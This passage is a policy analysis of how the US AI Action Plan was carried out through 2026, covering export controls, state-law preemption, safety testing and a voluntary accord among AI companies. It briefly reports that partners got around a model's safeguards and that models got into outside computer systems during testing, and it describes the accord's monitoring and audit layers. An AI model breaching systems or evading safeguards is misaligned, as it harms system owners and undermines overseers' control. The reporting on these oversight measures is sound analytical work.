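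In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with a different route, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center abroad without taking possession of a chip. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to send chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

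The plan had assigned chip enforcement to Commerce, which was to work with OSTP and the National Security Council on some of it. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually credit others with their own rules, and the wording suggests that people outside Commerce pushed for the tougher line.

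Commerce filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, the same day it named the 33 export groups. The two policies are less contradictory than their timing suggests, because the rule's exemption favors data centers that American companies own and the Qatar deal reserves two-thirds of the chips for them. In practice, the government seems to prefer exporting AI as a service that Americans run. That reduces the risk of diversion, but it fits poorly with the "AI sovereignty" Kratsios had offered in his address to APEC in Incheon. Four of the five countries that now need licenses belong to APEC.

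### Science data and the Genesis Mission

The plan recommended minimum quality standards for the messy federal data Kratsios had described on stage. It also called for secure computing systems at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation so that researchers could use restricted data.

Trump's order of November 24, 2025, turned this into a much larger project, the Genesis Mission. The order directed the Energy Department to build a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal datasets, AI models and automated labs. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems for the platform, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show it working on at least one of them. In February 2026 the department announced 26 problems.

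Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, over 30 times the $150 million he had cited on stage. Nothing else he discussed in his nine minutes there grew as much. But the committed money has not necessarily been spent, and the total doesn't show how much is going toward cleaning up data, the problem he had started with. The mission also leaves most of Palihapitiya's question about medical data unresolved, because the Energy Department doesn't control the Food and Drug Administration's files.

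### Six to nine months

The period Kratsios had promised on stage ended by April 23, 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, maintains a tracker of the plan's provisions and the officials responsible for them, and the Wilson Center reviewed the status of all 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reported that "several" recommendations had become working programs.

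The actions with clear dates give a mixed result:

| Action | Deadline in the order | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the public which rules hinder AI | None | Request published September 2025 | Done |
| Offer federal land for data centers | None | Four Energy Department sites named July 2025, five Air Force bases offered in October | Partly done |
| Issue guidance on neutral AI | November 20, 2025 | Issued December 11, 2025 | Done, three weeks late |
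| Set up the exports program | October 21, 2025 | Launched that day | Done |
| Select export packages | None | First 33 named November 16, 2026 | Done, about seven months after Kratsios's limit |
| Sign an export contract through the program | None | No contract announced | Not found |
| Make federal science data usable for AI | None in the July orders | Genesis Mission ordered November 2025, over $5 billion committed by July 2026 | Partly done |
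| Tighten enforcement of chip controls | None | License rule clarified May 2026, remote access rule in force November 2026 | Partly done |

Agencies mostly met the promise when they could do so by publishing a document. By April 2026, they had usually started but not finished work that depended on companies, foreign buyers or construction. Nine months was too short to build a large data center, but the delays in the exports program, the part of the plan that Kratsios had promoted most, are harder to excuse because they occurred inside the government. More than five months passed between the program's launch and the first day a company could apply, and nearly five more between the end of applications and the first selections.

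## Who welcomed the plan, who objected, and how have the objections fared?

Business groups praised the plan within a day. A coalition of unions, consumer groups and environmental organizations had rejected it before the White House released it.

### The welcome

The day after the summit, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release collecting favorable statements from more than 50 companies, trade groups and think tanks. It leaves out all criticism, so it can't show how opinion divided, but it is useful for seeing what each supporter hoped to get. The memory chipmaker Micron liked the treatment of chip factories as critical infrastructure. Meta wanted rules that suited the hundreds of billions of dollars it was investing in data centers. Chevron praised faster permits, and the National Mining Association saw a reason to keep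 coal plants running. The National Association of Realtors hoped for similar permitting rules for housing.

Among the plan's supporters, Anthropic, the Business Software Alliance and a wholesalers' association all noted that it reflected recommendations they had made. A public consultation is supposed to produce such overlap, but the overlap also gave critics some evidence for their claim that industry had written the plan.

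Anthropic's support was the most qualified. It welcomed the sections on infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, and said it looked forward to helping carry them out while ensuring "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and keeping export controls strong. The condition on export controls was relevant to the ongoing dispute over sales of H20 chips to China.

Support also came from outside the collection. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had sent OSTP two sets of comments. Its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* approved of the plan's "try-first" culture, comparing it to the "permissionless innovation" that R Street credits for America's success on the internet, where companies can launch products without asking the government first. But R Street considered the provisions on ideological bias unnecessary regulation, and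 it warned that a later president could easily undo a policy made of executive actions. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

### Did it serve the largest companies?

The coalition's answer to the White House was the People's AI Action Plan, which more than 90 groups endorsed, including the Service Employees International Union, the Consumer Federation of America and Friends of the Earth. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, helped launch it. Its directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. The coalition pointed to the industry's lobbying, its lists of requested policies and the officials' ties to Silicon Valley. (Sacks's investments became a larger controversy that November.)

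The coalition made this case before the government released the final text, so its argument concerned who had influence rather than particular recommendations. Its own plan was less detailed, setting out four goals (public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all) and leaving the policies to member groups. It was more specific about who should decide. It wanted teachers, workers, health care providers and affected communities to have a say in where AI is used, including the power to refuse some systems entirely. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, for example, objected to hospitals using untested AI that cuts labor costs at patients' expense.

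The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that joined the coalition, did respond to the text in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). EPIC criticized an instruction to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to review its Biden-era enforcement and set aside actions that "unduly burden AI innovation". It feared that a broad reading would put business ahead of consumers. In the White House collection, the Consumer Choice Center called the same provision "especially encouraging" because consumers would get new products sooner.

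Kratsios answered the general charge at CSIS a week after the summit. A company worth trillions of dollars has enough lawyers to comply with different laws in California and Colorado, he said, but "the smaller guys probably can't". He has a point, because the cost of reading and following a law doesn't shrink with the size of the company. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced models reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kratsios's argument also covers only regulation, and a startup gains little directly from faster permits for $500 million data centers.

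The plan's measures to help small companies and researchers have had mixed results. The Wilson Center reports that a federal program that shares computing power has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. But the government has not created the plan's proposed market for computing power, which could let startups and universities buy it without signing long contracts with a large cloud company. Small companies still struggle to sell to federal agencies. A single government contracting cycle can last twice as long as the time between funding rounds, even for well-financed startups.

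Smaller AI developers had a new reason to complain in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the White House was keeping its rules for reviewing advanced models private after discussing them with large developers. Critics feared this would give those companies a head start. The coalition's prediction about who would have the best access to the government has held up better than its claim that industry wrote the plan, which remains too strong because the plan also included measures that some companies disliked.

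### The ban on state laws that came back

Under the plan, the Office of Management and Budget is to work with agencies that run AI-related grant programs. Those agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award money, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective.

A few weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar measure from the tax and spending bill. The House had passed it as a direct ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, while the Senate's version had tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. In *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress accused the administration of reviving the idea without Congress. The group and 142 other organizations sent Trump a letter opposing the clause.

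The comparison is fair for the Senate's version of the moratorium, which also used federal money to put pressure on states. R Street, which supported the clause, also described it as consistent with the moratorium. But the clause was much weaker than the House's ban because it left every state law in force and covered only discretionary funding related to AI. The plan also promised not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* noted.

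At CSIS, Gregory Allen asked Kratsios whether the administration was trying to get the most out of its executive powers over the states. He mentioned the grant clause and another under which the Federal Communications Commission would examine its own authority. Kratsios called both "pretty niche" and said they showed how little the executive branch could do alone. He said the real solution would need Congress and some support from both parties.

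Less than five months later, Trump tried to do considerably more alone, with a December 11, 2025 order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department created it in January. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program money left over after they have paid for building networks. This measure was broader than the one Kratsios had called niche, because the broadband money has no particular connection to AI.

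On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Federal law can override state law without an explicit statement from Congress, for instance when a company cannot obey both. But a policy statement is only an agency's view of the law, and EPIC, a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state laws.

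Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which set duties for high-risk systems. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law in 2025 and were divided over it, so they might have weakened it anyway.

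Congress has still not passed a preemption law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

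On November 19 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would leave stricter state laws in place. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and one state required a report within three, the three-day rule would survive. Floor preemption would satisfy many of the groups that signed the 2025 letter, but developers would have to follow the strictest state's rules, which was Trump's complaint at the summit.

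Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue, though perhaps alongside a federal standard. The administration did return to the moratorium, as critics had predicted, but it could not get one without Congress, as Kratsios had said. The new Congress is less likely to pass the version of a federal law that the administration wanted.

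### Did the plan neglect safety?

EPIC said the plan ignored "well-documented harms to people and the environment". In the coalition's announcement, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the administration was "gutting oversight". Groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI responded more favorably. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the call for investment in interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does. LawAI, a legal research institute, also welcomed the support for this research and the plan's attention to AI's possible role in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank on AI security, liked the plans for responding to AI incidents and for making military AI reliable.

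These groups judged the plan by different concerns than EPIC did. The plan has a good deal on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models, and much less on discrimination, privacy or pollution. Even its security measures mostly support research and testing rather than restrict what a company may release. For example, the plan recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of their most advanced models, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but a developer could decline.

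Kratsios defended this balance at CSIS. He said the government had a duty to study such risks but could not let them become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy. He accused the Biden administration of being "manically obsessed with existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. In his view, safety belonged in the plan as one of more than 90 items.

He also explained what CAISI was for. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, he said, a biologist tries to get it to say something dangerous. The national laboratories have people who can do this, but the method is slow and hard to standardize. He wanted CAISI to develop better measurements that a bank, for example, could also use to check whether a model leaks customers' data. He contrasted this with the old AI Safety Institute, which he associated with diversity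 policy as well as weapons risks. The difference was smaller than he suggested, because the institute's published tests in late 2024 had covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

CAISI has continued testing models since its name changed. The Wilson Center lists its published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary study of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3, which CAISI conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center could not find out how agencies use the results.

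Biosecurity has gone less well. The plan called for enforced customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, and for those companies to share information about suspicious customers. Without sharing, a buyer rejected by one company can try another. Screening rules from 2024 still apply to federally funded research, but as of August 2026 the Wilson Center found neither the new enforcement nor the information sharing. The plan had assigned information sharing to OSTP, Kratsios's office. Some of the work may be secret, but a screening requirement has to be public for companies to follow it.

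### Reversal or extension?

The day after the summit, Goldman (2025) guessed in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that AI safety advocates would not regain influence through philosophical arguments. More likely, she wrote, "something goes wrong—and the public pushes back".

Several things went wrong in 2026. In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new model was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions, whose account the Wilson Center cites. In June, after the company's partners found ways around the model's safeguards, the administration used export controls to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta later disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during testing.

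Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and advanced AI on June 2. It encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access lets defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as friendlier to business.

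Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that the reviews take place in the Commerce Department and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used them for their top models. The government has kept the framework for the reviews confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The request is hard to dismiss as hostility to innovation, since ARI had praised the 2025 plan and companies also need to know the rules.

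On September 29 Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

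The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Kratsios attended the meeting, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board reviews by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

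One reading is that the administration reversed itself. In July 2025 Kratsios had described Biden's rules on testing models before release as a product of fear. Within a year Trump was asking for models before release, and then for outside audits. The accord also resembles the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included outside security testing. The June export restriction is the best evidence for this reading, because it was compulsory and applied to an American company's product.

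The other reading is that the administration extended its 2025 policy. The plan had already called for CAISI to test advanced models with their developers, and the accord leaves the companies in charge of their own safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation at the signing. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials believe that audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. For example, a company could be sued for misleading investors about a bad audit.

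The second reading fits the law better, because the government has created no general duty to test a model or accept an auditor's advice. But it understates how much the reasons for policy have changed. In 2025 Kratsios argued against letting risk drive policy, and in 2026 risk was the reason for both the June order and the accord. Officials remain divided. Curi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that it would slow development or protect the largest developers from competition.

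### Who decides what is neutral?

Critics of the order on "woke AI", including some supporters of deregulation, objected that political appointees would decide what counts as bias, because they run the agencies that must refuse to buy biased models. Developers usually sell versions of the same model to everyone, so a change they make to win a federal contract could also affect the answers the public gets.

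Parts of the plan add to this concern. As CSET explained, the plan tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks, although the guide never specifically mentions misinformation. Companies use the guide to decide which problems to look for. Removing subjects that one party dislikes is a political choice, even if including them was one too. The plan also calls for testing whether the Chinese government has shaped the answers of Chinese models, so the administration clearly understood that a government can do this.

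The administration answers that it is only choosing what to buy. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but should not pay for ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Those were real errors, and a buyer can reasonably refuse a product that makes them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the demand for AI free of ideological bias. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to avoid and names no conservative equivalent, which makes its neutrality harder to trust.

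No agency is publicly known to have canceled a contract under the order, but that is weak evidence that the danger has passed. The Wilson Center reports that the Government Accountability Office found four agencies, including the government's main purchasing agency, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. If an official had quietly steered a contract toward a politically friendlier model, those agencies' records might not show it.
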